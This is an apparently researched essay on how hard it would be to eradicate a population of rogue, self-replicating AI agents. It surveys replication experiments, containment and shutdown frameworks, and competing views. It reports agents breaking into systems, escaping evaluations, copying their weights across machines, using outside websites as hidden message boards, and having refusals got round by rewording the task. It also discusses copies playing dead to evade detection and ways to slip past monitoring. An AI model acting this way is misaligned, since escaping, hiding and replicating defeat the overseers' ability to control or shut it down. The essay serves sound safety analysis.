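# How hard it would be to eradicate a population of rogue AI agents

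## What a rogue AI population is and what removing it would involve

A rogue AI population is all the copies, running or stored, of AI agents that no person or organisation controls. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on computers over many steps. It can run commands, open web pages, send messages and write files, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Somebody normally starts an agent, gives it a task and can stop it, but a rogue agent keeps acting with nobody in charge. The members of a population might all descend from one escaped program, or they might run different models and pursue different goals. Anyone trying to remove the population from the world's computers would have to deal with all of them.

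Journalists use "rogue" more loosely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* applies the word to AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals that people did not intend. The second part of that definition includes an agent that misbehaves on its developer's own servers, where an engineer can still kill the process. Such misbehaviour was often in the news in 2026. It matters for eradication mainly as a sign of what agents can do, because stopping a program on a known machine is much easier than finding every copy on machines nobody has identified.

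Agents can copy themselves because a trained model is a file. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Weights on a disk do nothing until a person or a program loads them. Dormant copies are stored weights or instructions that are idle but could start again. They count as part of the population, so eradicating it means removing every dormant copy as well as shutting down every running one.

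### Agents with their own model and agents that rent one

A self-hosted agent runs its own copy of the weights on hardware that it rents, owns or has broken into. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a test in which Palisade Research, a security research lab, produced such an agent. It ran on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. The agent found a weakness in a remote computer, broke in, installed the software it needed, copied its weights across and started a working replica, which then attacked the next machine. In one run the agent moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a copy in each country. It had to transfer a large file, about 119 gigabytes according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The test took place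 in a laboratory against machines with weak defences, and the researchers told the agent which machines to attack, though not how to get in.

An API-dependent agent has no model of its own. It does all its thinking by sending text to a company's model and receiving replies through an API (application programming interface). The essay *personality self replicators* uses the example of agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a small set of text files and an open-source framework that calls an outside model. Such an agent only has to copy the text files to replicate. According to the essay, these agents probably don't threaten human survival, but they could do harm much as computer viruses do and could be about as hard to shut down.

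An API-dependent agent is vulnerable because every step of its reasoning passes through one company's servers, under some customer's account. To halt it, the company must first tell its requests apart from those of paying customers, then close the accounts it uses. Every copy that relies on those accounts then stops working, wherever its files are stored. The files survive as dormant copies, however, and would work again with a new account or another provider's model.

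No company has the same control over a self-hosted agent. If the weights are open, the developer cannot recall them after release. Palisade's test also showed how an agent running on a hosted model can set up a self-hosted one. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had agents built on those models install Qwen on the victim machine. Cutting off the hosted model afterwards would not have stopped the Qwen copies.

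### What a running copy needs and who controls it

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into four areas: acquiring resources, getting weights out of the place where they are stored, setting copies running on new computers, and persisting there. The institute tested five advanced models on 201 tasks in these areas, using a sealed environment with simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible. It concludes that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but that success on every task would not prove it can, because it might still fail to join them into one working sequence.

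Each of these tasks comes down to something that somebody else supplies and could, in principle, take away.

| What a running copy needs | Who can take it away |
|---|---|
| A model | The hosting company, if the agent is API-dependent; nobody, once open weights are in circulation |
| Hardware | Cloud companies and data-centre operators for rented machines; the individual owner for a hijacked one |
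| Power | The data-centre operator, the electricity company, or a householder at the wall socket |
| Network connection | Internet service providers and hosting companies, sometimes on a government's order |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Stolen access, in place of money | The rightful owner, who can change passwords, revoke keys and repair the flaw |
| Accounts | The cloud, email, telephone or financial service that issued them |

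No agent needs everything in the table. An agent that rents a server needs money and an account, which gives the cloud company and the payment company a chance to notice it. An agent on a hijacked machine needs neither, because the machine's owner pays for the electricity and the internet connection. It can keep running there until the owner notices something or replaces the machine.

A chokepoint is a resource with few enough suppliers that defenders can cut it off. Whether hardware is a chokepoint depends on the size of the model. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are so large that they must run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Small models can run on a wider range of hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic split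 a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone, but together they ran it slowly. People did the splitting, so the experiment is evidence about what hardware would suffice, but not about whether an agent could assemble such a cluster unaided.

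Some suppliers are building tools to cut off what agents need to operate. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent uses, which helps a company with agents on its own systems. It also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that stop working without a valid authorisation. That would reach further, but only if the countries with access to the most advanced chips agreed to build the mechanism into all of them.

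### Containing, suppressing and eradicating

Defenders could aim for containment, suppression or eradication. Containment stops a population from spreading or acting, without necessarily destroying it. Suppression keeps the population at a tolerable level through measures that never end. Eradication removes every running and dormant copy, so that the measures can end. Some people who have considered the problem expect a rogue population to become permanent, others think defenders could eradicate it, and others expect a continuing effort to keep it small. Unlike suppression, eradication requires defenders to be confident that no copy is left before they can safely stop looking.

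Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) is the fullest attempt to put these steps in order. Its definition, taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, covers systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher argues that governments need a plan for recovery if it is extremely costly, but that no plan made afterwards helps if it is impossible. Infrastructure therefore has to change beforehand so that recovery is possible, even if still very costly. His examples include power stations with a physical shutdown that people control and software cannot bypass, and robots that stop unless a human-run system keeps renewing their authorisation.

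Where recovery is possible, containment comes first. It targets what he calls survival dependencies: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. He thinks an advanced system would need all five to function across the globe, though some of them might be enough to keep it going in one region. Containment succeeds if the system can't operate freely, even if it survives. The next step is "threat neutralization", which cybersecurity manuals call eradication. It has to be complete before anyone lifts the restrictions, because lifting them while copies remain puts the defenders back where they began.

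Gruetzemacher gives a hypothetical example of how an agent could return after containment. The agent splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the news suggests that restrictions are easing, the program restarts the scattered model, and the agent resumes with some knowledge of why it failed the first time. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that gaining access to so many devices would take long planning and strong skills in hacking or persuasion. For eradicating agents after containment, he mentions AI built to hunt other AI, which he treats as untested. The only sure methods he names are leaving the containment in place indefinitely, which amounts to very expensive suppression, or replacing the affected networks and computers outright.

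He grades responses by how much they disrupt:

- Class 0 covers monitoring and targeted isolation, up to the disruption of a single data centre.
- Class 1 shuts down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cuts networks and disables robots.
- Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, with harm to perhaps billions of people who depend on it for food, water and medical care.

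The rule for moving up a class is that the damage from the AI should be of about the same order as the damage the response would do. Class 1 assumes, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, that the system runs on infrastructure the authorities can reach. A sophisticated system may have moved to consumer devices, in which case closing cloud regions would do a lot of damage and remove little of the system.

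He sorts systems that actively resist control by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves. A weak system with little foothold is a nuisance. A highly capable system that has only just escaped still depends on computers and connections that defenders can identify. He calls this short period the self-exfiltration window. If the system entrenches itself after that, it may control money or physical assets and prepare for countermeasures. The remaining case is a swarm of unsophisticated self-replicating agents, which are hard to eradicate because they are spread across cloud servers and household devices and keep copying and adapting. He treats accidental losses of control, such as runaway interactions between automated systems, as a separate problem to be handled with automatic circuit breakers.

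Under this scheme, the difficulty of eradication depends a good deal on when people notice the rogue AI. A capable system is easiest to remove in its first days, and a swarm is easiest to remove while it is small. But Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and he acknowledges that it covers little about cooperation between countries. Eradication depends on all three, because someone has to find the copies, including those abroad, and confirm that none remain. His paper sorts cases and responses but offers no evidence on how well any of the responses would work.

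### Where things stood in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a population of rogue AI agents sustaining itself outside its developers' control, though a small one could have existed without attracting attention. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), written in October, reports that agents have broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to hold them, but describes full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

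The incidents of that year fit his description. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from an evaluation that OpenAI was running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. That was a grave failure of control, but OpenAI could turn off the machines involved. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that OpenAI agents had used more than a dozen outside websites as hidden message boards. Instructions stored this way can outlast the agent that wrote them, but they are not a running copy of it. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists break-ins by Claude and Gemini models, at three organisations each,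 that began with misconfigured test environments.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had studied the same danger inside AI companies in the spring, with help from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of its report, models had become able to run small rogue deployments in pursuit of goals their makers might not share. Such a deployment uses its developer's hardware and electricity, and ends when the developer finds and stops it.

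The closest thing to a case in the wild came on 26 October. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported on a malicious agent that searched for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents for cryptomining, the use of computing power to earn cryptocurrency. A self-sustaining agent would need stolen computing power and income, among other things, but ordinary criminals want them too, and an agent that earns money for a human operator is malware under someone's control. In November, after disruptions at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible, while saying that he was 98 per cent certain the events were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the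 explanations pointed to technical faults, including a router installation and a software bug, and neither officials nor the companies reported any evidence of malicious AI.

It is harder to say how far agents were from managing it. On 12 October Anthropic published an experiment with a simulated network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers planted an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on one computer and gave it the task of spreading to the rest and setting up a working model on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps separately but could not carry them out in sequence.

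Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the programs, that the programs had been told to spread, and that the target machines required no password. This is a sound objection to the claim of an imminent outbreak, because breaking into defended machines is a large part of what a real population would have to do. But a model anyone can download did carry out the rest of the sequence. In October a large model could finish it, while models small enough for household gadgets could not. Anthropic estimated that small models would catch up by the end of 2026. It also expects agents on all kinds of hardware, "including some that aren't under human control" (quoted in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*), but says this prediction goes beyond its experiments.

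## The view that a rogue population becomes permanent

Some people expect that a rogue population would at some point become impossible to remove. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, states this view most strongly. The post describes autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which agents copy themselves onto new machines without help and change their methods when something blocks them. It claims that "ARA with full adaptation in the wild is beyond the point of no return".

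The scenario begins with an open-weight or leaked model that can earn enough to pay for its own survival and copying, and can avoid shutdown. By then people would already be sharing the weights on file-sharing networks, where nobody could delete them. Turning off the internet would halt the logistics that feed cities, and it still wouldn't eradicate the agents, because copies could remain on private computers and anyone who had downloaded the model could start it again. The author expects the number of running agents to level off eventually, with the population persisting much like an endemic virus, which "only needs to persist in one place to spread again".

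Several researchers who have tested self-replication use similar language. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the paper behind the Palisade test, write that "there is no single off switch" once an agent has left its original machines and begun to replicate. Co-author Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, went further, saying the world was rapidly nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. At Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, also expect that a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes their advice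 to harden systems but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with "a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked machines (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). Outside experts thought this might not be feasible (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

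Some people argue only that rogue agents would be hard to shut down, which is a weaker claim than that they would be permanent. One commenter on the CeSIA post argued that agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely even with a concerted global effort, because they could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each able to handle its security differently. The commenter compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have been very hard to eliminate fully even when governments spent heavily. But the same commenter thought the world could keep such agents from getting most of the supply of AI chips, and another replied that the more work the agents do, the easier they are to detect. The comparison with insurgents is also imperfect, because insurgents can get recruits and shelter from sympathetic people, while a rogue agent may have no human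 supporters.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Copies cost little to make.
2. Running copies do not depend on a common headquarters.
3. Each copy can differ from the others in where it runs and how it behaves, so discovering one does not expose the rest.
4. Dormant copies outlast any sweep.
5. Therefore, past some size or spread, no effort that people could afford would reach the last copy.

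In a test by Air and colleagues, the smaller models ran on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. After the transfer, each replica had its own copy of the weights and needed nothing more from the machine that made it.

Anthropic's October experiment is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2, the one open-weight model that completed the sequence, was too large for the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The operation therefore depended on one server, and shutting that server down would have ended the spread.

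There may also be no one with legal authority over the whole population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with one another, notes that no party could enforce a shutdown across all the systems such a population had reached. A company might believe it had retired its agents while some kept running as a "shadow population" that nobody oversaw.

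### Copies that differ from one another

Much of the argument depends on the copies being different enough that defenders have to investigate each one separately. If every copy rents from the same hosting company or breaks in through the same flaw, someone who examines one of them knows how to look for the rest.

In the Palisade test, Air and colleagues found that agents moved the weights in several ways and that replicas had different file locations, startup scripts and configuration formats. However, the researchers varied some of these settings themselves over more than 1,000 runs, so it is unclear how much of the variety came from the agents. The differences were also fairly shallow. The paper lists signals that a replicating agent gives off whatever its file names are, including very large transfers, unusual use of AI chips and network scanning. A defender could watch for these, although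 ordinary AI work also produces large transfers and busy chips.

Zhou and Freeman tested whether a model could cope with unfamiliar hardware. That ability would let copies spread across many kinds of machine. A model with 9 billion parameters got a working copy of a model running on eight of nine hardware types. Digital Trends describes a further test in which instances of the same model read notes left by earlier ones, and their success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. If agents can pass on what they learn, groups of copies that meet different obstacles could grow less alike.

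Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, is only partly persuaded. He told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that the Mirai botnet of 2016 already ran on many kinds of household device. People had to do some work to adapt it to each new type of chip. AI might automate that work, but he didn't think Anthropic had demonstrated this convincingly. He expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders without doing anything new. If he is right, the history of botnets is a better guide to whether a rogue population would become permanent than the agents' novelty suggests.

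### Dormant copies

The essay *Environments for killing AIs* (2013) explains the dormant-copy argument with a comparison to film piracy. A studio can find and remove the listing that people use to download a pirated film, but everyone who already has the film keeps their copy. To eradicate the film, the studio would have to find and purge all of their computers. The person who first shared it can't help, because they don't know who downloaded it. Similarly, defenders who captured a rogue agent and read everything it had stored might still not learn where all its copies were.

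The essay then considers turning off every computer on Earth and cleaning each one before it reconnects. Even with political agreement and police enforcement, this would take days. Hospitals have their own power supplies, some people would restore old files from memory sticks, and others would refuse to take part because they suspected a conspiracy. The essay concludes that the attempt would fail no matter how frightened governments were.

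For an open-weight model, the comparison with a film is almost literal, since many people have downloaded the file deliberately and lawfully. But the argument is ambiguous about whether those downloads count as dormant copies of the rogue population. The weights on a student's hard drive contain none of a rogue agent's instructions or memories. Somebody could use them to start a new rogue agent, but that could happen even if none of the old population had survived. If every download of a public model counts as a dormant copy, eradication is impossible by definition, even after every agent that ever went rogue is gone. The argument is more informative when applied to copies that agents themselves have left behind, or to weights that were never public.

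*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers a case in which an AI's weights have reached only a limited group. Authorities might then be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. The authorities might therefore succeed without being able to know it.

Gruetzemacher's warning that relaxing containment restarts the problem applies even when the agents have made no preparations. He thinks agents disabled during containment would probably start running again by default as the restrictions eased. An agent still active would probably keep quiet in the meantime. People would be tempted to restore normal networks because they would see no sign of trouble and every day without those networks would do serious harm.

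### Whether the conclusion follows

The conclusion is about the population's size or spread, but only some of the premises are. Easy copying increases its size, which gives defenders more to find, and a sweep that removes 99.9 per cent of ten thousand copies leaves ten. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats persistence as practical once agents start new copies faster than defenders take them down, which is also a matter of numbers. The lack of a headquarters and the differences between copies concern diversity, which probably matters more. One good detection rule might expose ten thousand identical copies, while fifty copies with nothing in common could take fifty investigations.

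There is probably no particular number of copies at which a rogue population becomes permanent. Even a population of two is beyond eradication if one is a well-placed dormant copy that nobody can find. If defenders can find dormant copies, a larger population means more work but not a different kind of problem. A count of running agents would therefore be a poor guide to whether a population had become permanent.

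The argument also depends on the agents' ability to adapt. A surviving copy can restart the population only if it can still grow in the conditions it finds. After a long campaign, owners would have fixed many of the flaws that agents had used, and suppliers would know what to look for, so a copy that resumed its old methods might fail at once. The CeSIA post makes its strongest claim only about agents that can fully adapt. It says early versions would probably be "very dumb" and that society could stop them if they became too disruptive, but it expresses uncertainty about how well society would respond.

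Full adaptation is the part of this view with the least evidence. The agents that learned from their predecessors' notes were repeating tests, and nobody was trying to stop them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI systems had shown the abilities needed to keep operating despite shutdown attempts only in certain laboratory settings. The Palisade and Anthropic experiments later that year showed more of the copying sequence, but neither tested the agents against defenders who were hunting them.

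Eradication might be technically possible but still demand more expense and disruption than societies would accept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out three conditions for an off switch to work: people must identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without causing something worse. A scattered population makes all three harder to meet, and the third depends partly on how much expense and disruption people consider acceptable. Gruetzemacher describes two remedies he considers sure to work. One is replacing the affected networks and computers, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. The claim that a rogue population would be permanent is therefore partly a prediction about what societies would be willing to sacrifice, which would depend on how much harm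 the agents were doing.

The 2013 essay defines "killing" an AI as depriving it of the ability to be a threat, which need not involve deleting every last copy. It proposes changing the computing environment so that a rogue AI cannot get enough powerful machines, mainly by monitoring about a million large local networks in places such as offices and universities. One reader objected that an AI that could find its way back online had not been killed. Under the definitions used here, the reader is right, because the AI would only be suppressed. But the author had accepted that some copies might be impossible to delete and still thought people could make them harmless.

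### Agents that rent their model

Much of the argument fails for API-dependent agents. Their text files are even easier to copy than weights, but the company that runs their model is in effect their headquarters, however much the copies differ in location and behaviour. Their diversity is also limited. A comment on *personality self replicators* notes that such agents can easily rewrite their instructions or switch models, but probably can't do much retraining because they don't possess the frontier models they rely on.

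To keep a dormant copy from resuming, providers would have to refuse it for as long as its files existed. Refusal would stop working if the agent moved to an open-weight model that was good enough for its purposes, and the original argument would apply again.

### What the view predicts

People on all sides could agree that a first sweep would miss some copies, but they disagree about what would follow. If rogue populations become permanent, agents should reappear even after a well-funded campaign, from copies that existed before it began. The survivors of each round should also be harder to find than the copies that defenders removed. The CeSIA post predicts that this selection would favour self-preserving behaviour, such as playing dead, and eventually push agents towards taking control. It gives a 60 per cent chance that fully adaptive replication would start an irreversible process and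 a gradual loss of control.

On this view, suppressing the population should become more expensive over time. Someone who expects lasting suppression would instead predict a roughly stable population and costs that societies can continue to afford, while someone who expects eradication would predict that the agents stay gone after the measures end.

These predictions would be hard to check. Years without rogue activity could mean either that the population had been eradicated or that it was dormant. A new outbreak would support the permanence view only if investigators could connect it to the old population, for example through notes that agents had handed down. Otherwise, someone might have started a new agent from public weights after the old population was gone.

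## The view that defenders could remove it

People who think defenders could remove a rogue population base their case on its need for hardware, electricity and usually money. One commenter on the CeSIA post expected self-supporting agents to live at the fringes of human society, constantly evading attempts to shut them down and with far less computing power than the AI companies. The commenter added that if the agents grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police. The commenter meant agents of roughly human ability or slightly above, and accepted that a superintelligent AI could manage all of this.

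### Hardware that few companies own

Capable models run on GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and a few companies own most of the good chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five are American companies with large security teams, so one government's laws apply to much of the hardware useful to a rogue agent, and people monitor it.

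An agent could break into a machine instead of renting one, but Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers exposed to the internet have GPUs with enough memory to run their models. They think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are both suitable and easy to break into, a step their experiment didn't test.

The concentration of ownership helps defenders less than the 71 per cent suggests. Epoch AI can't break down the ownership of a "significant minority" of AI computing power. The world's total stock had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. (Epoch uses the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, as a unit.) Ten thousand copies of the larger model in the Palisade test, each on two H100s, would occupy about 0.13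 per cent of that stock. A population big enough to alarm people would therefore need only a tiny share of the world's chips, even though rogue agents would struggle to get a large one.

### The cost of staying alive

Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, running one copy all year costs roughly $44,000 to $70,000, and running ten thousand costs $440 million to $700 million. The agents would have to keep earning this money, and each payment would leave a record with a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange or a cloud company. The commenter argued that agents spending even millions of dollars on computing would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which investigators have many ways to detect.

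A cloud company normally deletes a customer's files some time after payments stop, so rogue agents would also have to keep paying for dormant copies in rented storage, though not for those on hijacked machines.

Rogue agents would also have to compete with everyone else who uses AI. Another comment on the CeSIA post argues that companies will be running profitable agents before any agent can support itself. The two groups would compete for the same customers and chips, which would push down the price of AI work, or push up the cost of computing, until the two were about equal. A rogue agent would then make almost no profit. The companies certainly have much larger resources. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of capital spending by the biggest cloud firms in 2026.

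This is a good argument about honest work, but an agent that relies on fraud or stolen hardware doesn't have to match competitors' prices. The risk it faces instead is that its victims may complain.

### Whether payment is easy to stop

The first commenter conceded that it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime. But the agents would then try to spend the money on computing power from legitimate businesses, and the commenter thought defenders could stop these purchases fairly easily.

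Another participant doubted it, because locking agents out would mean policing everyone who buys or rents a single machine with eight H100s, a common unit for AI work. They guessed that a future frontier model might take up 5 terabytes, too much for one such machine, but that 8 to 12 of them could hold it and work together over an ordinary data-centre connection. Someone else roughly calculated that if a 10-terabyte model were spread over 20 machines, the connection would be a borderline constraint and the chips would run at perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of their capacity. So even a very large model might not need a specially built supercomputer. One reader added that they had rented three eight-GPU machines the week before without any identity check.

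In a further reply, the writer described how agents could get around stricter rules by hiring people to buy chips in shops or recruiting others to set up sham start-ups. The writer thought it would take an absurd amount of effort to keep agents from getting any chips at all, but expected the agents' position to worsen over time as the makers of newer chips took more care over who received them.

The two sides were partly arguing about different goals. The first commenter wanted to show that agents couldn't grow large, while the replies were about whether defenders could get the number to zero. Controls on payment seem well suited to limiting growth, because a cloud company can easily notice an unknown customer who wants a thousand machines. But a customer who wants one machine looks like any small start-up, and there are a great many of those. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies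 leave a lot of the world's AI computing power to others. Legitimate users may outspend rogue agents, but having so many of them also makes the agents harder to find.

The first commenter also argued that a world able to pause AI development could easily throttle rogue agents. The reply was that cutting the agents off completely might be much harder than slowing AI companies, because authorities can trace a company's employees.

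### Large files on monitored networks

Several security specialists were not alarmed by Palisade's replication experiment in May 2026, mostly because of the size of the files. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert quoted by Futurism, said that many of the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that the results might look much less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. An intruder that sends 100 gigabytes across such a network every time it takes over a machine is conspicuous. O'Reilly accepted that the experiment was probably the first of its kind, but pointed out that malware has been copying itself for decades.

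Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the agents had performed fairly standard intrusion steps. He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself, and he worried more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached". He was more concerned about the trend, because the success rate of Anthropic's models on the task had risen from 6 to 81 per cent within a year.

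The experiment gives some support to the point about size. In the second stage of one series, Air and colleagues recorded 49 runs in which the agent found the model files but only 22 in which it got them onto the next machine. They attribute most late failures to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room in their working memory. However, in a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. A network monitor would still show a very large download, but from a public site that developers use every day.

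O'Reilly and Watkins were mainly explaining why a population would have trouble getting started. Their reasons also apply to removing one from monitored networks, because surviving copies would be detected when they tried to spread again. But survivors would most likely be on unmonitored networks, where those reasons apply poorly.

AI companies have also lowered the priority of self-replication in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. This is weak evidence that removal would be easy, because a company might drop a threshold for other reasons, such as thinking that tests of more dangerous abilities mattered more.

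### What identical copies share

Defenders who capture one copy can study it in a laboratory for as long as they like, and much of what they learn about its weaknesses will apply to every other copy built on the same model.

The simplest way for defenders to find a rogue agent is to scan for its weights file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have identical hashes, so a scanner can recognise every exact copy of the weights. But if the model is open-weight, the scanner will also flag everyone who downloaded it lawfully. An agent can also change the hash by altering its weights even slightly, and the CeSIA post includes this among the tricks expected of a fully adaptive agent.

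The agent's instructions may be a better clue. In the run across four countries, each of Palisade's replicas passed the original prompt on to the next machine, so anyone who found that text on one machine could have searched for it on the others. However, the researchers designed the experiment this way, and an agent that could rewrite its own instructions could remove the clue.

Habits that come from training are harder for an agent to get rid of. The larger Qwen model often refused to join the attack, saying it was unauthorised. Air and colleagues counted refusals in 62 per cent of runs at the first stage, none at the second and 78 per cent at the third. A replica that refuses to attack ends its branch of the chain, so a habit like this could hold back a whole population, and defenders might look for messages that trigger it. But the figures also show how much one model's behaviour can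 vary with the circumstances. The researchers could get round refusals by describing the task differently, and further training can remove them. A message that stopped one copy would probably stop many others, but defenders could not count on it to stop them all.

### The easier case of a company's own machines

Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that, in May 2026, METR judged that AI agents from February and March of that year could not have made a rogue deployment inside an AI company robust to a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR warned that this could change quickly. An AI company owns the machines, keeps records of what they do and can switch them off without anyone's permission. Defenders on the open internet would have none of these advantages, so METR's judgement is little evidence about whether they could remove a population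 that has already spread beyond its developer.

### Smaller models and cheaper hardware

The argument from scarce hardware gets weaker as small models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The true gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Both of the smaller models that replicated in the Palisade experiment would fit on such a GPU. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that in about 18 months a model running on one consumer GPU will match GLM-5.2, the model that completed Anthropic's worm test. This is a practitioner's prediction, so it deserves less weight than Epoch's measurements.

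If agents can run on gaming computers, the five big cloud companies can no longer block them. Models small enough for those computers are also faster to copy. The 122-billion-parameter model in the Palisade test took up 119 gigabytes, and at the same ratio a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 27. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second, the larger file takes about 13 hours to send and the smaller one about three. In tests by Air and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter model moved its weights successfully in all 27 runs in which it located them. Size was not the only factor, since a 35-billion-parameter model succeeded in only 4 of 7 such runs.

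Other parts of the case are stronger. Legitimate users will still have vastly more computing power than rogue agents. An agent confined to household hardware will also be less capable than the models defenders can use, since even the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the frontier, by Epoch AI's measure. Identical copies will share flaws whatever their size, but a small model takes less computing power to retrain, which could make it easier for agents to create copies that differ.

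### What the view predicts

If this view is right, large rogue populations should be short-lived, because agents must spend more, move more data and deal with more suppliers as their population grows. Investigators who find one copy should regularly be able to trace many others from it. Successive campaigns should also cost less, and each new outbreak should be smaller than the last. If the permanence view is right, survivors should instead be harder to find.

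These arguments assume that defenders make a serious attempt. One participant in the CeSIA discussion put the chance that humanity would be cautious enough to hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60 per cent, partly because people might not make much effort against agents that caused no obvious harm. If a population survived for lack of effort, that would not show that removing it was technically impossible.

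The prediction is least certain for the last few copies. A population of ten thousand has large bills and a lot of network traffic, but a handful of small models on neglected home computers might spend nothing and send very little data. Defenders would therefore have fewer signs to help them find the remaining copies as they shrank the population.

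## The view that it would be suppressed but never eradicated

On a third view, defenders suppress the population but never eradicate it. They shut down the agents that do the most harm, tolerate the rest and keep spending resources on the effort. Someone who thinks that large populations are easy to find but the last few copies are not will probably hold a view close to this one.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

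The fullest statement of this view is *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a scenario written as an alternative to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Ånestrand supports the scenario with forecasts, but it describes what might happen and is not evidence that it would.

In this scenario, the first wave of rogue agents appears in mid-2026, when a sufficiently capable model becomes open-weight. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately release copies with some cryptocurrency to get them started. The population reaches about 100,000 running copies by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. This schedule already looks too fast, because no such population had been confirmed by late November 2026.

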